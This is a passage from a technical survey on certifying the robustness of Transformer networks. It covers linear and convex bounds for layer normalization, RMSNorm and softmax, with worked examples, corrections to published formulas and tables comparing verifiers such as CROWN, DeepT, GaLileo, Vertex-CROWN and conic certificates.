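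The other version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every α by gradient descent. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten networks with 140 tasks each, including the compact language model TinyBERT. They perturbed one word's vector and limited the total change to it. With one layer, the results were close to those of the fixed planes. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large as the fixed planes did, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, which has four layers, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller than these maximums.

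Tuning is slow. On the six-layer network for movie reviews, the average time to find a radius was 11 seconds with the fixed planes, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. The random starting values of α may account for part of this time. In one example that Liu and colleagues plot, o-BuFFeT needed about 600 steps to do better than the fixed planes. They suggest starting from the fixed planes instead, and Huang and colleagues start their mixtures very close to the fixed planes.

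Better product planes may also have little effect when other operations cause more of the error. In a test at a fixed radius on a three-layer network for movie reviews, o-BuFFeT improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter softmax bound improved it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%.

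## Bounding reciprocals, square roots and layer normalization

Normalization layers subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation to keep the values inside a network at a steady scale. How hard these layers are to bound depends on where the mean and standard deviation come from.

*Batch normalization* measures them during training and stores them. When the trained network runs, it turns a value x into

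w(x − m)/√(v + η) + b,

where everything except x is a fixed number. Back-substitution passes through this step exactly.

*Layer normalization*, common in Transformers, computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ afresh from the d values in each vector:

yᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, where σ² = [(x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²]/d + η.

The small *stabilizing constant* η, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. *RMSNorm*, which LLaMA and many later language models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared input. In both layer normalization and RMSNorm, the divisor depends on the uncertain input, so the verifier needs bounds for squares, square roots, reciprocals and products.

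### Lines for the three functions

The square and the reciprocal are convex for positive inputs, and the square root is concave, so chords and tangents are enough:

| Function | Input range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x | 0 < l ≤ x ≤ u | tangent, 2/p − x/p² | chord, (l + u − x)/(lu) |
| √x | 0 ≤ l ≤ x ≤ u | chord, (x + √(lu))/(√l + √u) | tangent, x/(2√p) + √p/2 |
| x² | any | tangent, 2px − p² | chord, (l + u)x − lu |

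In their 2020 work on Transformers, Shi and colleagues place the touching point p at the midpoint of the range when they can. They split x/y into a reciprocal and a product because the gap between x/y and a plane can be smallest somewhere other than at a corner of the rectangle. Their printed example puts the smallest gap, zero, at the center, but the gap at the corner (0.05, 0.05) is −0.5, so the example does not support the claim. The claim is still correct, because x/y is curved along the edges where x is fixed.

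The reciprocal has no upper line if its input range touches zero. Its input here is a square root, whose own input is an average of squares, so a lower line on a square that dips below zero causes trouble two steps later. For positive p, the tangent 2px − p² is negative wherever x < p/2. Keeping it non-negative over the whole range restricts the touching point:

- If l ≥ 0, use the smaller of (l + u)/2 and 2l.
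- If u ≤ 0, use the larger of (l + u)/2 and 2u.
- If l < 0 < u, use 0, which makes the lower line the constant 0.

For positive ranges, Shi and colleagues correctly derive the condition p ≤ 2l, but their printed formula for p takes a maximum where the condition requires a minimum. On [1, 5], the printed formula gives p = 3 and the line 6x − 9, which is −3 at x = 1. Taking the minimum gives p = 2 and the line 4x − 4, which is zero at x = 1. On [2, 3], the printed formula gives p = 4, which is outside the range. The resulting line, 8x − 16, is 4 too low at x = 2, while the tangent at the midpoint is only 0.25 too low at either end.

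All of these lines are valid lower bounds on the square because they are tangents. A verifier can also use any tangent if it cuts off the computed range of the variance at zero, which is sound because a variance is never negative.

### Layer normalization step by step

Let x₁ range over [2, 3] and x₂ over [0, 1], and ignore η, w and b. The mean is (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the first centered value is c = (x₁ − x₂)/2 and the second is −c. The variance is therefore c², and since c is positive, the first normalized coordinate is c/√(c²) = 1 for every input.

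A verifier that handles one step at a time and keeps only the range of each result gets a much wider answer:

| Step | Range |
|---|---|
| subtract the mean | [0.5, 1.5] |
| square | [0.25, 2.25] |
| average the two squares | [0.25, 2.25] |
| take the square root | [0.5, 1.5] |
| take the reciprocal | [0.67, 2] |
| multiply by the centered value | [0.33, 3] |

The last step pairs the largest centered value, c = 1.5, with the largest reciprocal, 2. These two values never occur together, because a larger c also means a larger standard deviation. The first step is exact only because back-substitution combines x₁ with the x₁ inside the mean. Separate intervals for x₁ and the mean would give [0, 2] for c, and the variance could then be zero.

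Linear bounds keep some of the connection between c and σ. With the ranges above and midpoint tangents, the chain gives

2c − 1 ≤ σ² ≤ 2c − 0.75,

c − 0.125 ≤ σ ≤ 0.895c + 0.224,

1.776 − 0.895c ≤ 1/σ ≤ 2.834 − 1.333c.

The McCormick planes L₁ and U₁ for the product of c and 1/σ then bound the normalized coordinate between about 0.66 and 2.42. Averaging the two upper planes lowers the upper bound to about 1.83. In this example, the verifier has to take the range of the variance from the table, because the line 2c − 1 is zero at c = 0.5 and a range computed from that line alone would leave the reciprocal without an upper bound.

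The remaining looseness comes from errors that are largest at different inputs. The error of the lower line on the square is largest at the ends of the range, while that of the chord above the reciprocal is largest between them. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that for any method that bounds one operation at a time, the error in the terms that grow with the square of the perturbation is a sum of separate worst cases, although no single input need produce them all.

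### When the variance bound reaches zero

If x₁ ranges over [1, 3] and x₂ over [0, 2], then c ranges over [−0.5, 1.5] and the variance can be zero. With η = 10⁻⁵, the reciprocal is at most 1/√η, or about 316, so the step-by-step upper bound is 1.5 × 316 = 474, which is useless because the true value never exceeds 1.

Part of the difficulty lies in the function itself. As c passes through zero, the normalized coordinate jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1 within a few hundredths. *Power law graph attention* (2026) gives a general limit on this steepness. If the variance before adding η is at least v₀, a change of length r in the input moves the output by at most

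r · max|wᵢ| / √(v₀ + η).

In a vector with hundreds of entries, however, a variance bound of zero often results only from squaring each entry separately. For example, if half of 256 entries are 1 and half are −1, the standard deviation is 1. If the vector can move by a Euclidean distance of 1, any single entry of the centered vector can move almost to zero, so squaring the entries separately gives a lower bound of only 0.002 on the standard deviation. But the entries cannot all move that far at once. The standard deviation is the length of the centered vector divided by √d, and a change of length r shortens that vector by at most r. The standard deviation is therefore at least 1 − 1/√256, or about 0.94, and its reciprocal is at most 1.07 instead of about 500.

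This calculation applies directly to a normalization layer that acts on a perturbed word vector. For later layers, the verifier must first bound how far the whole vector can move.

### A limit that costs nothing

Layer normalization also limits its own output. Before the gain w and the bias b, the normalized values z₁, …, z_d add up to zero and their squares add up to at most d. If z₁ = t, the other values add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). Then

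t² + t²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |t| ≤ √(d − 1).

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this limit to stop errors from growing with depth. Each output of a normalization layer has a range no wider than 2|wᵢ|√(d − 1), however loose the bounds on the layer's inputs. The limit still holds with the stabilizing constant, because the constant only makes the normalized vector shorter. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) calculates how much shorter the vector becomes.

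In the two-coordinate example, the limit is √1 = 1, which lowers the upper bound from 1.83 to the exact value. The limit is much weaker for wide networks. With 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, it is 27.7, while the root-mean-square size of a normalized value is about 1. The limit is also a constant, so back-substitution loses all dependence on the input at that point.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm needs the same chain without the centering step. *Hista and Numca* (2026) proves that the length of RMSNorm's output is at most √d times the largest gain. Therefore, no coordinate can exceed √d in size before the gain is applied, a slightly larger limit than for layer normalization. The same paper bounds the steepness by the largest gain divided by √η, which is again very large for small η.

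The range of a single coordinate is easier to find without the chain. Ignoring the gain, write it as

zᵢ = xᵢ/√(xᵢ²/d + R),

where R contains η and the other entries' squares, each divided by d. This expression increases with xᵢ, and for positive xᵢ it decreases with R. If the range of xᵢ is positive, the smallest value therefore occurs at the lower end of xᵢ with the largest R, and the largest value at the upper end with the smallest R. When the entries vary independently, this range is exact.

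If we ignore η, the formula gives [1.26, 1.42] for x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [0, 1], while separate intervals for each step give [0.89, 2.13]. For layer normalization, applying the formula to the centered values as if they were independent narrows the range from [0.33, 3] to [0.44, 1.35]. The formula gives only ranges, so a verifier that needs sloped lines has to combine them with the linear chain.

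### Training without the division

Many verification papers avoid the problem by changing the network. Shi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + bᵢ, which is affine and needs no approximation. All of their certified radii in the previous section come from networks with this change.

They also trained networks with standard layer normalization for comparison. The table shows average certified radii in Euclidean distance and, as before, the average distance to the nearest word that changes the classification:

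| Network | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Distance to word | Radius as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 layer | simplified | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | simplified | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Movie reviews, 1 layer | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
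| Movie reviews, 1 layer | simplified | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 | 69% |
| Movie reviews, 2 layers | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.02% |
| Movie reviews, 2 layers | simplified | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 | 50% |

The simplified networks have certified radii roughly 25 to 100 times larger, with almost the same accuracy. Networks without normalization have radii within 8% of these, so the division causes nearly all of the reduction in radius.

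The raw radii understate the difference, because the words are 14 to 25 times further apart in the standard networks. As a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, the simplified networks' radii are hundreds to thousands of times larger. The words are probably further apart in the standard networks because the first normalization layer comes straight after the word vectors. Making these vectors longer hardly changes the layer's output, so training does little to keep them short.

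Later work also omits the division from layer normalization. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) drops it in its exact verification of Transformers, because dividing by a small variance would loosen the bounds on the variables. Shao and colleagues only subtract the mean in the Vision Transformer they verify, which reads text in photographs and has five layers and about 700,000 parameters. Across six datasets, they certified 96% to 99% of correctly read images against pixel changes of 0.001, and 41% to 75% against changes of 0.005. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds a certifiably robust vision model with CenterNorm, which omits the division, and reports that this also makes training smoother.

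### What the simplified certificate proves

A certificate for a network without the division in layer normalization does not apply to one that keeps it, just as a certificate for a network retrained without max-pooling does not apply to the original. Two networks with similar accuracy on test examples may still behave differently under perturbation. Shi and colleagues' results also do not show that standard layer normalization makes a network less robust, because the true radius of their one-layer Yelp network could be anywhere between 0.019 and 15.4.

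Someone free to choose the architecture can reasonably use the simplified layer, at least in small networks. The accuracy comparison covers only networks with one or two layers, so it provides little evidence about deep models, which may depend on the division for stable training.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) offers another replacement, the piecewise-linear BandNorm. The paper's verifier may return "unknown" when a perturbation crosses between linear pieces, so the paper also considers removing the final normalization. Each class score is then linear in the last layer's vector, and the closed-form minimum over a box determines exactly whether a change to that vector within the box can alter the prediction.

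At the final normalization, a verifier can often get this simplification without changing the network. The margin between two classes has the form A/σ + k, where A is linear in the vector before normalization and k is a constant from the biases. Since σ is positive, the margin is positive exactly when A + kσ is, so the verifier does not have to bound a reciprocal or a product. With RMSNorm and no biases, k is zero and the verifier only needs the sign of the linear function A. This does not work for normalization layers inside the network, because later nonlinear operations depend on the size of the output as well as its sign.

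### Networks that keep the division

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) uses CROWN on a two-layer Transformer with standard softmax and layer normalization to prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another, even when the word vectors change slightly. For removal, the certified radius was 0.0091, and an attack first succeeded at 0.03. For preservation, the certified radii were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks first succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, respectively. The true radii are therefore at most about 3 to 10 times the certified ones.

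This gap is much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues found, but an optimized attack usually finds closer counterexamples than a search over whole words. Swapping one word for its nearest neighbor moves the vector more than 300 times as far as the certified changes do.

Zhang and colleagues work with larger models. They describe the possible values of each vector by polynomials in shared variables instead of by pairs of lines, which keeps the products of queries and keys exact. They then test whether the word that an attention head weights most stays the same when every entry of every word vector can change. The table shows the percentage of cases certified, with the share in which no attack succeeded as the upper limit:

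| Model and layer | Largest change | No attack found | Polynomials | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 |

The first row is the strongest evidence that a verifier can handle full layer normalization well. GPT-2 normalizes its vectors before attention, and the polynomial method comes within three percentage points of the maximum using only proved bounds.

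The polynomial results for second layers are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimate its error from samples, and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound, but samples can miss the largest error, so these are not proofs. They also searched for counterexamples to their certificates on 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found none. The error can be bounded with a full proof, but on a small four-layer test network the proved bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

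Ataei keeps GPT-2's weights unchanged but perturbs the vectors after normalization, just before they enter an attention head. By the steepness limit, a certificate that covers all changes of length up to ρ after normalization also covers all changes of length up to r before it, provided that r · max|wᵢ|/√(v₀ + η) is at most ρ and the variance stays at or above v₀. If the standard deviation is at least 0.5 and the largest gain is 2, r can be up to a quarter of ρ.

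## Bounding softmax

Given scores x₁, …, x_K, softmax returns the weights

p_j = exp(x_j) / [exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_K)].

At the end of a classifier, softmax converts the class scores to probabilities. It never changes which class ranks first, so a verifier that only has to prove the predicted label can leave it out. The verifier needs bounds on softmax when the property concerns the probabilities themselves, or when softmax is inside an attention layer.

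### Score differences

Shi and colleagues (2020), working on Transformers, bound the exponentials, add them, bound the reciprocal of the sum and multiply it by exp(x_j). Both factors depend on x_j, but the McCormick planes bound their product as if they varied independently. With two scores in [−1, 1], exp(x₁) can reach 2.72 and the reciprocal 1.36, so interval arithmetic allows a weight of up to 3.69.

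Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(x₁) removes the product:

p₁ = 1 / [1 + exp(d₂) + … + exp(d_K)], where d_j = x_j − x₁.

Only exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal remain. DeepT, a Transformer verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses this form.

The weight p₁ falls when any difference rises. If d_j lies in [l_j, u_j], the smallest and largest possible weights are therefore

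p_min = 1 / [1 + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_K)],

p_max = 1 / [1 + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_K)].

When two scores each lie in [−1, 1], their difference lies in [−2, 2], and the constant bounds on each softmax output are 0.119 and 0.881. These bounds are exact when the scores vary independently. In attention, the scores in one row share a query, so the difference between two scores is, up to a fixed factor, the dot product of that query with the difference between their keys. Bounding this dot product directly can give a narrower range than subtracting the ranges of the two scores.

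### The linear chain

Constant bounds lose the connection between the weights and the scores. To keep it, the verifier can bound each step by lines. For the exponential, the upper line is again the chord, and the lower line is the tangent at a point t:

exp(t)(d − t + 1).

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, combine the rules of Shi and colleagues and DeepT and choose

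t = min{ln[(exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l)], l + 1}.

The first option makes the tangent parallel to the chord, as DeepT requires. The second limits how far right the tangent point can be. At the left end of the range, the tangent has height exp(t)(l − t + 1), which is negative if t is larger than l + 1. Negative lower lines could reduce the lower bound on the sum to zero, and then the reciprocal would have no upper line. With the limit, each exponential's lower line stays at or above zero, so the sum is at least 1. The reciprocal is then bounded by its own chord and tangent, as in layer normalization.

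The limit makes the upper bound loose on wide ranges. It takes effect when a difference has a range wider than about 1.75, and the lower line is then exactly zero at the left end. If this happens for every difference, the lower bound on the sum falls to 1 and the upper bound on p₁ rises to 1, no matter how many other scores there are. Recent tools still use such chains. BuFFeT, the 2026 verifier of Liu and colleagues, bounds the exponentials and then the reciprocal of their sum, as Shi and colleagues did.

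DeepT also enforces the condition that the weights add up to 1, which Shi and colleagues did not use. Suppose three scores all lie in [−1, 1] and attention averages the values 0, 1 and 3 with the resulting weights. Each weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787. Setting every weight to its minimum gives a lower bound of 0.254 on the average, but those weights add up to only 0.19. When the weights must add up to 1, the lowest average within these ranges puts 0.787 on the value 0, 0.150 on the value 1 and 0.063 on the value 3. This raises the lower bound to 0.340, which is closer to the true minimum of 0.426.

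### Convex bounds

The chain replaces a curve with a line at every step, and the errors compound. Wei and colleagues delay this replacement for as long as they can. They look for convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds, because a convex optimization solver can use these directly.

Their *exponential-reciprocal* bounds follow the same steps as the chain. For the lower bound, they replace each exponential with its chord C_j(d_j) and keep the reciprocal exact:

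p₁ ≥ 1 / [1 + C₂(d₂) + … + C_K(d_K)].

This is convex because it is the reciprocal of a positive linear function. For the upper bound, they keep the exponentials exact and replace the reciprocal with its chord:

p₁ ≤ p_min + p_max − p_min p_max [1 + exp(d₂) + … + exp(d_K)].

The minus sign in front of the convex sum makes this concave. No tangent is involved, so the limit on the touching point is not needed.

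The *log-sum-exp* bounds start from the logarithm of the weight,

r = ln p₁ = −ln[1 + exp(d₂) + … + exp(d_K)].

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so r is concave. Since p₁ = exp(r), the upper bound is the chord of the exponential between ln p_min and ln p_max, evaluated at r. With two classes, the lower bound replaces r with its own chord and then takes the exponential. With more classes, it is

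p₁ ≥ exp(x₁) / [C₁(x₁) + … + C_K(x_K)],

where the chords now run over the ranges of the scores themselves. These ranges are usually narrower than those of the differences, which makes the chords tighter. However, the denominator now overestimates exp(x₁) too, while the difference form has an exact 1 in its place. Wei and colleagues therefore add a shifted version, which first subtracts the score whose range has the largest midpoint from all the others.

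They prove that the exponential-reciprocal bounds are never looser than the linear chain and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one. The log-sum-exp lower bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one only with two classes. Suppose there are three classes, with x₁ ranging over [4, 6] and the other two scores over [−1, 1]. At the center, p₁ is 0.987 and the exponential-reciprocal lower bound is 0.952, but the unshifted log-sum-exp lower bound is 0.639, well below even the constant bound of 0.909. The shifted version coincides with the exponential-reciprocal bound here because x₁ has the largest midpoint.

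Back-substitution requires planes, so Wei and colleagues replace each curved bound with its tangent plane at the center of the score ranges, which is also a sound bound. No other plane under the same convex bound leaves less volume between the two, by the same center argument as for max-pooling. The verifier makes one linear approximation after combining the steps, instead of one at every step, as in the chain.

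### Two classes

With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(d)) is a sigmoid of −d, so the methods can be compared with the sigmoid tangents from earlier. The table gives the height of each line for d in [−2, 2], with the curved bounds replaced by their tangents at zero:

| Bound | Lower, d = −2 | Lower, d = 0 | Lower, d = 2 | Upper, d = −2 | Upper, d = 0 | Upper, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
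| Linear chain | 0.412 | 0.206 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.825 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.370 | 0.210 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.648 | 0.324 | 0.000 | 1.046 | 0.665 | 0.284 |
| Sigmoid tangents | 0.881 | 0.473 | 0.065 | 0.935 | 0.527 | 0.119 |
| (exact weight) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |

The height at zero determines the area under a line, and by this measure the chain's upper line is worse than the constant 0.881. Because of the limit, the chain's tangent to the exponential touches at −1. This tangent is zero at d = −2, so the upper line starts at 1.

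The log-sum-exp lines enclose about half the area that the chain's lines do, but six times the area that the sigmoid tangents do. A verifier should therefore treat a two-way softmax as a sigmoid. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions* extends this idea to three outputs.

That paper, in full *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), writes the first weight as

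p₁ = σ(−r₁), where r₁ = d₂ + ln[1 + exp(d₃ − d₂)].

Every step is then a function of one variable. The method encloses each result in a polynomial in shared variables plus an error term. The shared variables preserve the dependence between weights when the method subtracts one from another, whereas separate intervals would pair the largest value of one weight with the smallest value of the other.

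### How much the convex bounds help

Wei and colleagues measured the average gap between each bound and the true weight on 100 random score boxes, with 1,000 sampled points in each. For weights that tend to be small, where an upper bound of 1 is loosest, the chain's upper bound had a gap at least ten times that of the constant bound. The log-sum-exp upper bound had about half the gap of the exponential-reciprocal one, almost regardless of the number of classes.

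The lower bounds differed less consistently. The exponential-reciprocal bound was only slightly better than the chain. The better of the two log-sum-exp bounds reduced the gap by a further factor of 2.5 or more for small weights, but did not reduce it further for a weight that clearly dominates the others.

To see how this affects verification, they put the tangent planes into back-substitution and tested three MNIST classifiers with self-attention. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images certified:

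| Network | Largest pixel change | Linear chain | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
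| Big | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Big | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

The shifted version was best in every row, but it did not certify every image that the others did. Wei and colleagues report that the four methods together certified 2,628 cases, compared with 2,572 for the shifted version alone. These totals cannot be right as printed, because the percentages in the table give 2,837 for the shifted version. The gain also depends on the network. On a Transformer for movie reviews, no bound's certification rate exceeded the chain's by more than 2.2 percentage points.

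### GaLileo

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax as one function of all its scores instead of decomposing it. Its lower plane meets p₁ at the corner of the score box where p₁ is smallest, and its upper plane meets p₁ at the corner where p₁ is largest. To find a plane's slope in each score, the method holds the other scores at that plane's corner and takes the smaller of softmax's slope at the corner and its average slope over that score's range. This avoids treating every combination of ranges as a separate case.

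The lower plane is unsound as printed. Let x₁ range over [0, 1] and x₂ over [−1, 0]. The smallest p₁ is 0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Softmax has slope 0.25 there, and its average slope along either range is 0.231, so the plane is

0.5 + 0.231x₁ − 0.231x₂.

At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, this equals 0.962, while p₁ is 0.881. The soundness proof does not account for how moving one score changes the slope in the other. Here, softmax flattens as both scores move away from the corner. Using the smallest slope anywhere in the box, 0.105, would make the bound sound and extend DeepPoly's sigmoid rule to several inputs.

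The reported radii are therefore not certificates unless the code uses a different formula. Zhang and colleagues compared GaLileo with the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues on networks whose layer normalization omits the division. On movie reviews, GaLileo's radii were up to 9% larger with three layers and 16% to 38% larger with six. On Yelp reviews, they were 1.45 to 2.91 times as large with six layers. The paper's headline figure of 3.24 does not appear in its table of results. The two methods had similar running times.

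### Vertex-Softmax

A bound on each weight is often more than the verifier needs. In attention, it usually has to bound one weighted sum of the softmax outputs,

F = c₁p₁ + … + c_K p_K,

where the coefficients c come from the value vectors and the later layers. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact minimum of F when each score s_j can vary independently in its range.

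Let y_j = exp(s_j), and hold every score except s_i fixed. Then

F = (c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D),

where A is the sum of the other terms c_j y_j, and D is the sum of the other y_j. The derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)².

Its sign does not depend on y_i, so F only rises, only falls or stays constant as s_i crosses its range, and its smallest value is at one of the two ends. From any minimum, each score in turn can move to an end of its range without increasing F, so some corner of the box attains the minimum. Replacing c with −c gives the same result for the maximum.

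A box for K scores has 2ᴷ corners, too many to test for a long sequence, but only K + 1 of them need testing to find the minimum of F. F is a weighted average of the coefficients, and raising s_j pulls this average towards c_j. At the minimum, every score whose coefficient is below F must therefore be at its upper bound, and every score whose coefficient is above F at its lower bound. Scores whose coefficient equals F make no difference. Because the minimum is not known in advance, the verifier sorts the coefficients and tries every cutoff between the two groups. Running totals let it compute F quickly at each cutoff, so the whole calculation takes time proportional to K log K, mostly for sorting.

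In the earlier example, the coefficients are 0, 1 and 3, and each score lies in [−1, 1]:

| Scores at their upper end | F |
|---|---|
| none | 1.333 |
| the one with coefficient 0 | 0.426 |
| those with coefficients 0 and 1 | 0.658 |
| all three | 1.333 |

The minimum is 0.426, compared with 0.340 from the constant bounds and the sum-to-one condition.

The coefficients must be fixed numbers before this can be used in a network, but the value vectors also depend on the input. Rezazadeh and Davoodi replace each uncertain coefficient with its lower bound, which is sound because softmax weights are never negative. Their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, bounds the scores, the values and any later layers by back-substitution.

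On classifiers that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 by attending to 16 image patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images certified rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tested small attention blocks against slower methods:

| Test | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
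|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16, changes up to 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 tokens, width 32, changes up to 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Residual block, changes up to 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| Residual block, changes up to 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |
| Seconds per case | 0.16–0.19 | 1.5–3.7 | 268–395 | 0.03–0.07 |

The first two rows are each based on 24 cases. In the third row, α-CROWN did better because tuning its slopes helped more than using an exact softmax did.

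In a full block with later layers, the sorting still takes almost no time, but preparing its inputs is slow. On MNIST, a hybrid that takes the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each class needed 1.13 seconds per image, of which sorting took about 0.0002, compared with 0.11 seconds for CROWN. On Fashion MNIST, the hybrid raised the share of images certified from 5.6% to 14.0% for pixel changes of up to 0.02. These networks all have a single attention block, so the results give little indication of how the method performs in deep Transformers.

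### What boxed scores lose

Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest sound bound possible from the coefficients and score ranges alone, because some combination of scores in the box attains it. But the network may never produce that combination, since scores that share a query often move together, while the box lets them vary independently. The box also omits any connection between a token's score and its value. In a small test with one attention row, Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute 0.048 of the remaining gap of 0.205 to the score box and 0.157 to bounding the values separately.

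The second loss matters even for tiny perturbations. Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, and another has score u and value 1 − u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is σ(u)(1 − u), which ranges from 0.472 to 0.523. A method that bounds the score and value separately pairs the largest weight, σ(0.1), with the largest value, 1.1, and gets an upper bound of 0.577. This exceeds the true maximum by slightly more than the width of the output's range. Shrinking the range of u to ±0.01 makes both the error and this width about ten times smaller, so their ratio hardly changes.

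Ataei proves that this problem affects every bound that uses only score intervals and value ranges. The conic certificate in the same paper avoids it by tracking products. The certificate covers one linear function of a single attention head's output, and each input token vector can vary within its own ball.

The certificate puts the token perturbations and the attention weights in one list and introduces a matrix with a new variable for the product of every pair. For a real input, the matrix entries are exact products, but that condition is not convex, so the certificate requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the matrix entries never imply a negative value for the square of a linear combination of the original variables. The head's output is then linear in these variables, because each product of an attention weight and a token perturbation is itself a variable.

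The certificate represents softmax using the logarithm t_j of each attention weight a_j, where t_j equals the score minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. It imposes a_j ≥ exp(t_j) exactly, bounds a_j from above by the chord of the exponential, and requires the weights to sum to 1. Ataei proves that the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation radius. The output generally changes in proportion to the radius, so the relative error goes to zero as the radius shrinks.

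Ataei compared the certificate with CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Both baselines bounded softmax with the convex bounds of Wei and colleagues. The table gives the median error, measured as a share of the output's range of motion. The perturbation is relative to the length of each token vector, and "boxed" is a separate certificate that bounds the attention weights and the values independently:

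| Query | Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Boxed | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

The conic certificate was tighter than both baselines in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its advantage was largest when the query varied. At the smaller perturbation, CROWN beat the boxed certificate for each type of query because its linear bounds preserve some of the connection between scores and values. At the larger perturbation, CROWN was slightly worse than the boxed certificate with a fixed query and much worse with a varying one. Up to 500 tuning steps changed α-CROWN's median disadvantage by less than 0.1%.

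This precision takes much more computing time. In these tests, each head attended to five tokens, and the conic certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. With 13 tokens and a varying query, the conic certificate took 382 seconds.

In Ataei's complexity results, the difficulty comes from the query-key product. If each token varies in a box, finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if one of them supplies the query. With a fixed query, each score depends on only one token, and the exact worst case can be computed efficiently, in a median of 0.13 seconds per head on GPT-2. A verifier can therefore skip the relaxation when the token at the query position is not perturbed, but only for a single head, because in later layers the query generally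 also depends on the perturbed tokens.

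## Finding where precision is lost and recovering it by splitting ranges

A negative lower bound on the margin is inconclusive. If an attack finds no counterexample, the user has to find where precision was lost to decide what to improve.

Precision loss has three common causes. The function may curve so much over its input range that even the best linear bounds are far from it. Loose bounds in earlier layers may make that range wider than necessary. Or the verifier may split the function into steps and bound each one without accounting for their shared input.

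### Measuring the loss at each neuron

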